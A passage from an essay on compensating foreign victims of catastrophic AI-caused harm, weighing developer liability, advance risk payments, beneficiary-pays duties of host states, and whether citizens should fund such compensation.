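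The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or any minimum assets. Its drafters recognise that victims could not absorb such losses, but a developer with $5 billion could still lose no more than $5 billion. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) raises a different objection to strict liability, which is that it could leave the people it protects worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth.

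Foreign victims could perhaps use the bill, although it does not mention them. It applies if the harm affects the state that enacts it or if the model was available there. If California passed it, the families of patients killed in Kenya might be able to sue over a model sold in California, provided at least 100 people had died or the attack met another threshold. The disruption of the hospitals alone would probably not count, because the bill defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States or the enacting state. An American judge might also send the case abroad, as Keenan did with the Bhopal lawsuits.

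Trout's insurance proposals do not discuss foreign victims. Weil discusses them briefly, warning that a country may struggle to enforce its judgments against a developer with few assets there, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would help with a $1 billion loss, but a $10 trillion loss would bankrupt the developer, and the treaties would then mostly increase the number of people with claims on it.

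### Whether risk is itself a harm

If nobody can pay enough after a disaster, the people at risk might ask for payment beforehand. The 2006 principles give them no right to this, but one moral argument for it is that imposing a risk on people without their consent wrongs them even if the disaster never happens.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates whoever is hurt, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the danger. Those exposed could then pool their payments to compensate the eventual victims. Nozick finds the third option plausible if imposing a risk already crosses a person's moral boundary, perhaps because it causes fear.

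Fear is a poor basis for compensating people for the risk of AI, since it would leave out a farmer who has never heard of the technology. Claire Finkelstein gives a broader basis in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risk as well as injury, so they are worse off when someone raises their chance of dying, even if they survive. John Oberdiek argues in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) that imposing risk on people reduces their autonomy. For example, a hidden trap on a path takes away a safe route, even from a walker who happens to go another way.

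Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). If "risk" only describes what an observer does not know, a family living near a chemical plant loses nothing from the risk of a gas leak that was never going to reach them. If it means that a certain share of people in the family's position get hurt, being in that group does not itself injure them. On this view, the plant's neighbours can complain about sleepless nights or falling house prices, but not about the mere probability of a leak.

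Perry's argument is strong against paying twice, once for the danger and again in full for the injury, but it is weaker where nobody will be able to pay for the injury. A motorist who imposes a small risk on pedestrians normally has insurance, so a pedestrian who gets hurt has a real prospect of compensation. Foreigners exposed to a $10 trillion loss have no such prospect. A payment in advance would give them part of the security that a promise of later compensation cannot, and the case for it does not depend on whether risk is a harm.

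### How much to pay in advance, and to whom

The earlier figures give a starting price. The calculation assumes that 80 per cent of the loss would fall outside the United States, where about 7.9 billion people live:

| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| After subtracting the $0.5 billion that liability could be expected to recover | $9.5 billion |
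| Part of the remainder that foreigners bear | $7.6 billion |
| Payment per person abroad | $0.96 |

The probability is the weakest part of this calculation. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the payment would be about ten times larger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects to a tax on AI risk because nobody knows how much each developer contributes to the risk.

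Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates a risk and also predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy for experts who expect most others to be honest. The government would ensure that most respondents were independent so that developers could not dominate the survey. This would collect opinions better than a committee might, but the estimates would still be unreliable if nobody knew enough about the risk.

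Someone must also decide how bad each disaster would be. Trout gives that task to a government agency such as the US Department of Homeland Security, which might count mainly American losses. A fairer scheme would let the exposed countries appoint some of the experts and help value the damage.

The price also depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Suppose the yearly chance of everyone dying is 1 in 10,000 and each life is valued at $1 million. The payment is then $100 a year for each person, or about $800 billion a year for the whole world. Using the same value for everyone avoids the usual result, which is that imposing the same danger on poor people costs less.

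Dividing $7.6 billion a year among individuals would give each person 96 cents, and much of the money would be wasted on administration. Paying governments is simpler, but they may spend the money on other things. A savings fund would grow too slowly, because ten years of payments would cover less than 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, and developers would help decide how that money is used. This could protect foreigners, but it also returns that money to the industry that endangers them. It would be better to let exposed countries choose protection that they control, such as disease surveillance, vaccine stocks and hospital systems that work offline. These measures help whether or not AI causes the next emergency, and they can reduce damage that nobody could afford to repair.

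### When payment should not buy permission

A serious objection to this scheme is that developers and their governments may treat the payment as permission. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a small-scale example of this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and this continued after the fine ended. A host state that paid foreigners $7.6 billion a year might likewise feel entitled to continue the activity.

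A correct price would answer part of this objection. A developer that had to pay the full expected cost of the harm would abandon projects that were not worth that cost and could pay less by making the others safer. But if the true risk were ten times the estimate, a payment based on the estimate would be too low to stop a project that ought not to continue.

The countries that receive the payment have also not agreed to the risk. Nozick notes that someone who crosses another person's boundary and pays afterwards keeps most of the gain, because they avoid bargaining for permission. A country that rejected the risk could return its 96 cents but would still be exposed to a worldwide epidemic. Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because a single refusal could stop almost any risky activity.

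Payment should therefore cover only the risk that remains after the host state has taken due care. If a developer has skipped a necessary safety test, the host state must stop the work until the developer does the test, however much anyone offers to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. They also point out that a regulator can demand that a company take precautions against harms that would cost more than the company is worth.

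Accepting the money should not waive later claims, as it did under the Marshallese settlement. The host state should forbid any project that carries a substantial chance of killing most of humanity, because nobody could correct the price afterwards and most of the people who had accepted the money would be dead.

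## Whether a state that profits from a risky industry owes foreigners

If a frontier AI developer cannot pay for the danger it creates, foreigners may turn to the host state. One reason is that the host state profits from the industry:

1. The host state gains from frontier AI development through tax, jobs, investment, and military and political power.
2. The industry endangers people abroad who did not consent to the risk.
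3. Whoever keeps the gains from imposing a risk on others must cover its costs.
4. The host state therefore owes those people compensation.

The third premise is familiar where the party that gains also runs the activity. India's Supreme Court relied on it in the Oleum gas case, and the law review article *Benefit Principle* argues that the benefit from a harmful activity determines the form and substance of liability for accidents. But a host state only shares in the proceeds of the developer's business, for example by taxing profits, and does not run it.

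Profiting from a risky industry is not enough by itself to make a state liable for the harm that industry causes abroad. Partners in a traditional partnership share debts as well as profits, which suggests that the state should too, but shareholders take profits without owing the company's debts. The host state bears more responsibility than an ordinary shareholder because it also sets the safety rules.

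### Gain, causation and ability to pay

Benefiting from harm is a separate reason to pay for it, distinct from causing the harm or being able to afford the cost. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, the philosopher Butt separates these reasons with an example of four islanders who live on a root crop and each need 200 kilos a year. D secretly tries to divert an underground river to D's own land, but by mistake sends all the water to B.

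| Islander | Usual harvest | Harvest after the diversion | Connection with C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 kg | 700 kg | Can most easily afford to help |
| B | 200 kg | 400 kg | Gained from it |
| C | 200 kg | None | Suffered it |
| D | 200 kg | None | Caused it |

After D dies, C will starve unless someone gives C 200 kilos of food. A could give that much and still have 500 kilos left. But A's surplus comes from working from dawn to dusk, while B's comes from the event that ruined C. Butt finds it objectionable to require A to provide the food simply because A has more, and argues that B's gain is a separate reason for B to provide it.

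The three grounds can also point to different states. Suppose a host state lets an AI developer skip its safety tests, a second state collects most of the tax because the developer records its profits there, and a third is very rich but has no AI industry. If the developer's model then causes a disaster abroad, the host state should pay because it was careless, the second because it gained, and the third because it can afford to. The state that should pay because it benefited may therefore not be the host state.

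In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) argues that polluters should pay first. Where no polluter can fairly be charged, as when those responsible are dead, Caney would divide the costs by ability to pay. Among the wealthy, Caney asks more of those whose wealth came from endangering the climate, because they cannot claim to have acquired it justly.

### How a gain could create a debt

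Butt's main argument is that people who condemn an injustice but refuse to give up what it brought them are inconsistent, and so undermine their own condemnation. Suppose an enemy tampers with a will so that a house goes to a stranger instead of the dead couple's child. The stranger would be inconsistent in this way if he expressed sorrow but kept the house. Barry and Wiens give a different reason for giving up such gains. They argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* that people who keep them typically help the harm to continue.

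Page (2012) argues in *Give it up for climate change* that the states benefiting most from activities that cause climate change should bear the greatest burden of preventing it.

Robert Huseby rejects the principle altogether in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015). One objection is that it treats similar people differently. If two countries are equally rich through luck, it charges only the one whose luck came from somebody else's injury. It also helps only those victims whose injuries made a third person better off, even if others are equally badly hurt. Critics say that a general duty to reduce undeserved inequality would explain why beneficiaries should pay, without these odd results.

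*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* answers with the example of a law firm that unfairly passes over women for promotion. Men who gained from this, even innocently, seem to owe something to those women in particular, not just to unlucky people in general. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) also defends a special tie between the people who gain and those who lose from the same injustice. However, *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the beneficiary-pays principle is defensible only as a rule about fair shares, not about repairing wrongs.

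The law firm example is persuasive, but a host state differs from the men in it because a government that licenses and promotes an industry does not profit by luck. This makes it easier to justify making the state pay, though part of the justification is then the state's control over the risk, not its gain.

### When nobody did anything wrong

On Butt's account, the gain and the loss must come from an injustice. If a developer followed every rule and the host state took due care, there may have been no injustice. The victims would then have no claim on Butt's account, just as they have none under the law of state responsibility.

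Caney offers a way around this problem. If stepping on a certain spot injured someone on the other side of the world, and nobody could have known it would, making the walker pay would seem unfair. It would seem much less unfair if the walker gained from the step and paid no more than that gain. Caney therefore accepts liability without fault for past emitters who benefited, up to the amount of their benefit.

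*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* supports a similar conclusion with a story about two fishing villages. The upstream village catches more fish than it needs and stores the surplus in snow. Neither village knows that the river can run out of fish, but eventually it does, and the people downstream go hungry. Nobody is to blame, yet the upstream villagers ought to share their store.

The fishing story fits AI imperfectly, because the upstream villagers hold the fish that their neighbours lack, whereas a host state's tax revenue did not come from the people its industry endangers. A closer equivalent to the fish is the money the industry saves by not paying for the risk. If insurance for foreign victims would have cost $2 billion a year and nobody bought it, the industry gained up to $2 billion a year because people abroad bore the risk without compensation. That sum is a more defensible measure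 of the gain made at foreigners' expense than the industry's whole contribution to the economy.

A state's lack of fault is not a decisive objection to holding it liable for benefiting from harm. *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability* (Couto 2018) compares liability for benefiting with liability for causing harm without fault. In its example, someone pushes Betty in front of a motorcycle and flees the country. The blameless rider, Adam, injures Betty, who misses a job interview, and Jennifer gets the job instead. Strict liability would make Adam compensate Betty, and the benefit principle would make Jennifer do so, although neither did anything wrong. States have already accepted liability without fault for damage from falling satellites, so they need a better reason than innocence to reject a debt based on benefit.

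García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, doubts that charging beneficiaries instead of polluters avoids the difficulties of charging polluters. Victims must still connect their injury to the activity that produced the gain, and the reasons of fairness that excuse an ignorant polluter may also excuse an ignorant beneficiary. Making that connection is a serious problem in the case of AI, but ignorance is a weak excuse for today's host states.

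### Where the gains from AI fall

Private investment in AI is heavily concentrated in the United States. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, it came to $109.1 billion there in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out government spending, which matters particularly in China.

Tax revenue from the developers themselves is a weaker example of a gain. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. In the United States, a company without taxable profits normally owes no federal income tax, and it can use past losses to reduce later tax bills.

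Suppliers make more of the profit. Nvidia, whose chips many developers use to train their models, recorded $11.1 billion in income tax expense for the financial year that ended in January 2025. But in July 2025 Congress let companies immediately deduct the full cost of much of their new equipment and domestic research, which postpones some of the tax on the industry.

Some of the suppliers are in other countries. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits. If gaining from a risky industry creates a debt, both may owe a share, even though the leading developers are based elsewhere.

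Foreign investors also bear some of the losses. When OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, $30 billion was to come from SoftBank, a Japanese company. If the investment fails, SoftBank's shareholders will lose money, while American engineers and builders will keep the wages they earned.

A host state can also gain power even when its developers lose money. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Control over advanced chips gives the government a bargaining tool and occasionally income. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow Nvidia to sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the sales.

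The first premise is therefore true of the United States, but much of the gain is hard to price. One can estimate it roughly from what a government gives up to keep the industry. If it forgoes $5 billion a year in tax for that purpose, it presumably values the industry at $5 billion a year at least. This method can overstate the gain, because a tax break may result from successful lobbying.

### Three objections

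A host state might say that it gained little, or that it never asked for the gain. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider, whom Butt discusses, imagines a householder whose neighbour has paid for a new driveway. An enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions, and the workers pave the householder's driveway instead. Fullinwider thinks the householder owes nothing, because the benefit was involuntary.

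Butt replies that the householder may owe part of the cost. If the work cost £500 but was worth only £200 to the householder, paying £200 would not make the householder a victim, though paying the full £500 would. A small gain therefore creates a small debt. A host state can rarely object that it did not want the gain, since governments usually compete to attract AI companies.

A disaster might also leave the host state worse off overall. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* discusses white South African businesses that profited under apartheid but argued that they would have done better without it. It still seems right to ask them to contribute from those profits. A host state could likewise owe something from its earlier gains, though it might have little left to pay with.

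Another objection is that foreigners benefit from AI too. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its model Claude was outside the United States. But benefiting from an activity does not necessarily cancel a claim for the harm it does. *Compensating beneficiaries* considers people harmed as a side effect of a rescue that leaves them no worse off overall, and may even have saved their lives. They can still have a claim to compensation for that harm.

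On this view, a Kenyan patient injured by an attack on a hospital could claim even if a chatbot had once helped the patient find work. A farmer who had never used AI would have no benefit to set against the claim. The objection is still awkward for supporters of the benefit principle, because if gain creates a debt, countries whose companies profit from using AI should also contribute. The host state would remain liable even if they did.

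The last objection is that another state would have built the same systems. The host state may then have made little difference to the danger, which weakens the argument that it should pay because it caused the harm. But this does not reduce its gain. If the industry would otherwise have gone to a rival, the host state has gained tax revenue and investment and has also denied the rival a military advantage. A government that justifies its AI policy by the need to stay ahead of another country implies that hosting the industry is worth a great deal.

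Using a rival's probable misconduct as the standard of comparison also raises a moral problem. A thief is not entitled to keep a bicycle just because somebody else would have stolen it. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that in some cases the right comparison is with what people ought to have done, not with what would probably have happened. For AI, that would mean comparing the actual outcome with one in which every capable state had regulated its developers properly.

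### Two host states with equal risks

Suppose that two imaginary host states, Norland and Sudland, have equally dangerous developers. Norland's developer makes large profits and pays tax on them. Sudland's loses money, and the state has gained only some jobs and a few useful military tools. Both states took due care, but each developer causes an accident abroad that leaves $20 billion of damage after the developer and its insurers have paid all they can:

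| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| State's gain from hosting the industry | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Unpaid damage abroad | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Most the state owes because it gained | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Damage still unpaid | None | $14 billion |

The gain determines which state should pay and the most it can owe, but not how much the victims are due. People injured by Norland's developer cannot claim $60 billion for a $20 billion loss just because Norland gained that much. People injured by Sudland's developer also lost $20 billion and are due that amount, but Sudland's gain limits its debt to $6 billion. To recover the other $14 billion, they need another ground, such as a treaty or the greater ability of richer states to pay.

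Benefit would also be a useful basis for sharing the cost of a single disaster to which both developers contributed. If the unpaid damage was $20 billion and the states divided it in proportion to their gains, Norland would pay about $18.2 billion and Sudland about $1.8 billion. This avoids working out how much of the harm each model caused, but it is hard on Norland if Sudland's developer was responsible for most of the harm.

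The benefit principle alone would also do a poor job of encouraging safety. Like a judgment-proof company, Sudland could lose no more than a fixed amount, $6 billion, however large the accident. The limit should therefore apply only to a state that took due care. A state that neglected its duty to prevent harm should owe full reparation for the damage its neglect caused, whatever it gained.

Host states could agree in advance on a simple measure of their gain, so that nobody would have to put a price on military power after a disaster. For example, each could promise to cover unpaid foreign losses up to a fixed percentage of its developers' total sales since the agreement began. With a rate of 5 per cent and sales of $400 billion, the limit would be $20 billion. Using sales instead of profits would mean that a state still owed money even if its developers were losing money.

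## Whether citizens should pay for their state's risky industries

If a host state promises to cover damage abroad, its residents pay. *Distributing states duties* (Collins, 2016) points out that a state cannot carry out such a duty unless people under its authority lose something. Those people include some who campaigned against the industry, some who could not vote and, if the state borrows, some who are not yet born.

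Iraq's debt for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait shows how long citizens can keep paying for their state's actions. The United Nations made Iraq pay $52.4 billion into a compensation fund, and the payments ended only in 2022. By then, Saddam Hussein's regime had been gone for nineteen years, and most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

Hardly anyone would blame those younger Iraqis for the war, but people can owe money without being to blame. The philosopher David Miller gives the example of a driver who damages someone else's car while rushing a person to hospital. The driver acted admirably but still owes the owner for the repair. The political theorist Anna Stilz calls this kind of duty "task-responsibility", as opposed to "blame-responsibility".

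Unlike the driver, most taxpayers did not cause the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* recounts Joel Feinberg's discussion of societies that punish a whole family or clan for one member's wrong. This practice conflicts with the idea that people answer for their own voluntary acts. A compensation tax isn't a punishment, but it still needs a justification that a dissenter could accept.

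Suppose a democratic host state owes compensation because its regulator let a developer skip a safety test. One resident owns shares in the developer and votes for the ministers who promote it. Another has campaigned against it for years. A third immigrated last year and pays tax but cannot yet vote. A fourth person lives in an authoritarian host state that made the same mistake.

### Miller's mob and Miller's firm

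In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller argues that members of a nation can share liability even for acts they opposed. He starts with smaller groups, such as a rioting mob in which some people smash shops while others only shout or run alongside. Miller calls the mob a like-minded group. He would divide the repair bill equally among its members, because all of them contributed to the riot and nobody can work out exact shares.

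Miller's other example is a firm controlled by its employees, who vote to keep a cheap process that pollutes a river. Miller thinks the outvoted minority must help pay for the clean-up because they get fair benefits from the firm and had a fair chance to influence its decision. Miller calls this a cooperative practice.

A mob is a poor model for a country. Ulaş (2011) argues in *Miller's Models and their Applicability to Nations* that like-mindedness becomes too vague as a group grows. A firm is a better model for a host state, whose legislature settles AI policy by majority vote.

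Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, also rejects Miller's argument from the polluting firm. Wong belongs to a club whose members vote each Sunday on what to do. Another member, Lee, keeps starting fights in bars, and the majority always votes down Wong's proposal to expel Lee. Wong enjoys the club and has a fair say in it, but only Lee owes anything to the people Lee hits. The example shows that benefiting from a group and having a vote in it are not enough to make a member owe compensation. It is a weaker objection to Miller's own example, because the firm decided to pollute, whereas the club never decided to fight. A regulator's decision to waive a safety test is the state's own act, so the host state is more like the firm than the club.

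On this account, the shareholder and the dissenter both pay. Miller excuses an outvoted minority only if the decision was so offensive, or so far outside the majority's powers, that it justified something like civil disobedience. The immigrant benefits but has no vote, and the citizen of the authoritarian state has no fair chance to influence its decisions.

### Stilz on democratic authorisation

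Stilz, in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), derives citizens' duty to pay from the state's authority. People need a common legal system to protect their freedom from one another, so anyone who thought about it calmly would endorse a state that provides one. Stilz concludes that they authorise that state whether or not they chose to join it. To have this authority, the state must guarantee their personal safety, basic subsistence and freedom of belief and expression, and give them equal rights and a vote. Its citizens then share the task of repairing the harm it does, even when it made a grave mistake, provided its decision was a reasonable interpretation of their rights. If they did not share this task, Stilz warns, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines".

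In *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, Steinhoff raises a strong objection to treating a need for protection as a form of consent. In his example, a private agency insists on protecting a philosopher who has refused its services. It charges a fee and does the job better than the police, but one day it mistakenly takes a neighbour's gun. The philosopher needed the protection but surely doesn't owe the neighbour compensation. Steinhoff argues that elections would not change this, because a restaurant owner who can vote for the head of a protection racket has not authorised the racket.

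In *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, Begby (2012) makes the narrower objection that Stilz's argument could cover only state acts that are unjustified but excusable. Begby doubts that any real case, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, qualifies.

That limit makes Stilz's argument awkward to apply to AI. The argument works best if a government honestly tested a model but wrongly concluded that it was safe. However, a state that took due care owes nothing under the duty to prevent harm, so citizens would have no compensation to share. If ministers instead approved the model as a favour to a donor, the state would certainly owe compensation, but the approval could not be a reasonable interpretation of citizens' rights. The argument therefore applies only where the state was honest but careless, such as when its regulator had too few inspectors.

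### Pasternak on taking part in the state

Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, starts from the premise that people who knowingly take part in what a group does share responsibility for repairing the harm the group does, even if their part is small and they disliked the decision. On this view, citizens take part in what their state does when they pay taxes, obey the law and vote.

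Their participation must also be genuine. In a review of Pasternak's book *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Collins explains that participation is genuine if people could stop without undue hardship, or would continue even if they could stop. Few people can easily leave their country, so for most the test depends on whether they would remain citizens anyway. Pasternak relies on surveys in which most citizens of democracies regard their citizenship as an important part of who they are.

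Pasternak's account is hard on dissenters. Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, notes that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards opposed their government's part in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Pasternak would still allow the state to charge them for it. The account may also be too lenient towards free riders, since a career criminal who exploits the state and has no wish to support it might owe nothing.

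Steinhoff describes a juror who votes to convict a serial killer while the other eleven vote to acquit. The defendant goes free and kills again. The lone juror served willingly but does not seem to owe the victim's family anything. This is a convincing argument against a personal debt but a less convincing one against a tax, because if the courts ran a compensation fund for such families, the juror could hardly object to paying the same tax towards it as everyone else.

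Collins doubts the surveys, since people can feel attached to a country they would leave if they could. Pasternak accepts that some national and oppressed minorities, such as Catalans and African Americans, include many people who do not take part in the required sense. The immigrant probably does take part in that sense, having chosen the country, though a refugee with nowhere else to go might not.

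Pasternak thinks most people under a highly authoritarian government should not pay. Many Iraqis served in the army or attended rallies in 1990, but repression and propaganda left them little chance to decide whether they wanted any part in the state. Pasternak would instead pursue the people to blame. Collins asks why democracies should not do the same if this is feasible in a dictatorship.

### Whether voters are part of the state

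Holly Lawford-Smith's *Not in Their Name* (2019) argues that ordinary citizens are almost never culpable for what a democratic state does, because they are not part of it. On this view the state consists of the government and its employees, about 300,000 people in Australia. They share the blame according to their roles, so a postal clerk bears far less than the head of the border patrol. One difficulty is that taxpayers also keep the state running, much as the clerk does. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose the job, while citizens have little choice about paying tax.

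In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether voters usually belong to the state, but they agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have and how far public deliberation, rather than just vote counting, shapes decisions. Both accept that Swiss voters are part of their state. Officials have wide discretion in decisions about frontier AI and often rely on confidential test results, so it is hard to describe a bad licence as the voters' own act.

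But Lawford-Smith's conclusion is about blame, and the joint article treats a duty to repair harm as a separate matter. A person whom nobody should blame might therefore still have to pay tax towards compensation. The people who are to blame also could not pay much by themselves. If 300,000 officials split a bill of $2.3 billion, the size of the Marshall Islands property awards, each would owe about $7,700, and most of them would have had nothing to do with the decision.

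Applied to the four people, the accounts give roughly these answers:

| Person | Miller's firm | Stilz | Pasternak | Lawford-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Pays | Pays | Pays | Not culpable as a citizen |
| Dissenter | Pays | Pays | Usually pays | Not culpable |
| Immigrant without a vote | Unclear | Does not pay | Probably pays | Not culpable |
| Citizen of an authoritarian state | Does not pay | Does not pay | Usually does not pay | Not culpable, unless employed by the state |

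A simpler argument for a modest tax in a democracy is that the foreign victims are innocent too, and they bear the entire loss if nobody else pays. It is better for millions of people to lose a few dollars each than for a few thousand to lose their livelihoods. Steinhoff rightly replies that this doesn't show why these particular taxpayers should pay rather than somebody else. That is a good reason to look for a better payer first, but if there isn't one, it hardly justifies leaving the victims with nothing.

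The same argument applies under a dictatorship, but less strongly. Victims abroad should not lose their claim because the government mistreats its own people. They should, however, collect from the developer, the responsible officials and state-owned companies before taking money that would have paid for schools.

### Dividing the bill

Pasternak would divide the cost according to blame, but this is almost never practical. Equal shares are suitable if the state did wrong in a reasonable attempt to protect its residents' rights, or if the wrong was egregious and the residents are rich. Otherwise, those who benefited should pay, if the state can identify them. Equal shares among genuine participants are mostly a fallback. Collins objects that if people are charged because they are wealthy, the richest should pay more.

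The United States has roughly 340 million residents, so a $2.3 billion bill split equally would cost each of them about $7. A $2.3 trillion bill would cost each about $6,800, or $27,000 for a family of four.

The next table compares a worker who earns $30,000 a year and owns no shares with a shareholder who earns $300,000 and has gained $50,000 from the AI industry. In this example, all residents together earn $25 trillion a year and have gained $1 trillion from the industry.

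| Method | Worker's share of $2.3 billion | Shareholder's share of $2.3 billion | Worker's share of $2.3 trillion | Shareholder's share of $2.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $7 | $7 | $6,800 | $6,800 |
| In proportion to income | $3 | $28 | $2,800 | $28,000 |
| In proportion to benefit | Nothing | $115 | Nothing | $50,000, the whole gain |

For the smaller bill, the choice of method hardly matters to the worker, and collecting $7 separately from everyone would waste effort. Equal shares of the larger bill would take more than a fifth of the worker's annual income and about 2 per cent of the shareholder's. Charging by benefit is the fairest of the three methods to the dissenter, but even if the state took all the gains, $1.3 trillion would remain unpaid. A very large bill therefore has to fall mainly on income, whatever one thinks about who deserves to pay.

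Governments rarely bill citizens separately for compensation the state owes. They cut spending, raise taxes or borrow instead, and Collins notes that each affects people unequally. Cuts hurt those who depend on public services, and extra government debt can raise interest rates for anyone who needs a loan. A government that absorbs the cost is therefore still choosing who pays, and the burden may well fall on the poor.

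### Charging the industry first

A levy on developers addresses much of the dissenter's complaint, because it takes the money from those who ran the risk for profit. It addresses less of the complaint if the regulator was also careless, because the government then pays nothing for its own failure. A levy is also unfair to careful developers, who would pay for a careless rival's accident, unless the rate rises with the risk each developer creates.

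A 5 per cent levy on annual sales of $400 billion would raise $20 billion a year, enough to cover the $2.3 billion bill in about six weeks. Paying the $2.3 trillion bill would take 115 years without interest. At 4 per cent, interest in the first year alone would be $92 billion, more than four times what the levy raised, so the debt would keep growing. A higher levy would help only until it bankrupted the developers, and a disaster on that scale might already have bankrupted them.

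Developers might also move their headquarters and research staff to a country without a levy, and the old host state would then lose both the revenue and its power to supervise the work. Charging the levy on sales within the country, wherever the company is based, removes part of the incentive to leave. But it does not cover sales made elsewhere, so the main host states would need to agree on a common rate.

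Customers may end up paying as well. If a developer passed on the whole levy, a $20 subscription would rise to $21. Charging people who benefit from the product is acceptable, but many of them live in the countries the levy is meant to protect. A subscribing clinic in Nairobi, for example, would help pay for Kenya's own compensation. Competition would limit how much of the levy is passed on, since a developer cannot easily raise its prices if a rival without the levy offers a similar model for less.

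### Debts that pass to the next generation

To pay the largest bills, a government would have to borrow. If it repaid $2.3 trillion over thirty years at 4 per cent interest, it would pay about $133 billion a year, or $390 per resident. A child born on the day of the disaster would turn 18 with twelve years of payments left.

The usual defence of such debts is that a state remains the same legal person when its government and population change. Otherwise it could escape any obligation by waiting, and nobody would lend it money for thirty years. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe the state as a structure of roles that can survive changes in the people who fill them. This explains why the state still owes the money, but not why a twenty-year-old citizen should help pay it.

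One answer is that the twenty-year-old also inherits the state's roads, courts and universities, and perhaps an economy that AI has made richer, and so should take on the state's debts, just as someone who inherits a house takes on its mortgage. Unlike an heir, however, a newborn citizen cannot refuse the inheritance. The comparison also justifies passing on debts only up to the value of what the next generation receives, which might be very little after a catastrophe.

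Pasternak instead bases the duty on what people do as adults, arguing that today's citizens share responsibility for the lingering effects of old wrongs because they now take part in the state. As Collins reports, this argument applies only if the state was democratic both when it committed the wrong and when it pays. By that standard, Iraqis owed nothing after 2003 for the invasion of Kuwait, although the law required them to keep paying until 2022.

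The case for making later generations pay for an AI disaster is strongest if they also share in AI's gains, which nobody can yet promise. A levy that builds up a fund before any accident partly avoids this problem, because it takes money from the companies and customers who benefit now, while voters can still decide whether the risk is worth taking.
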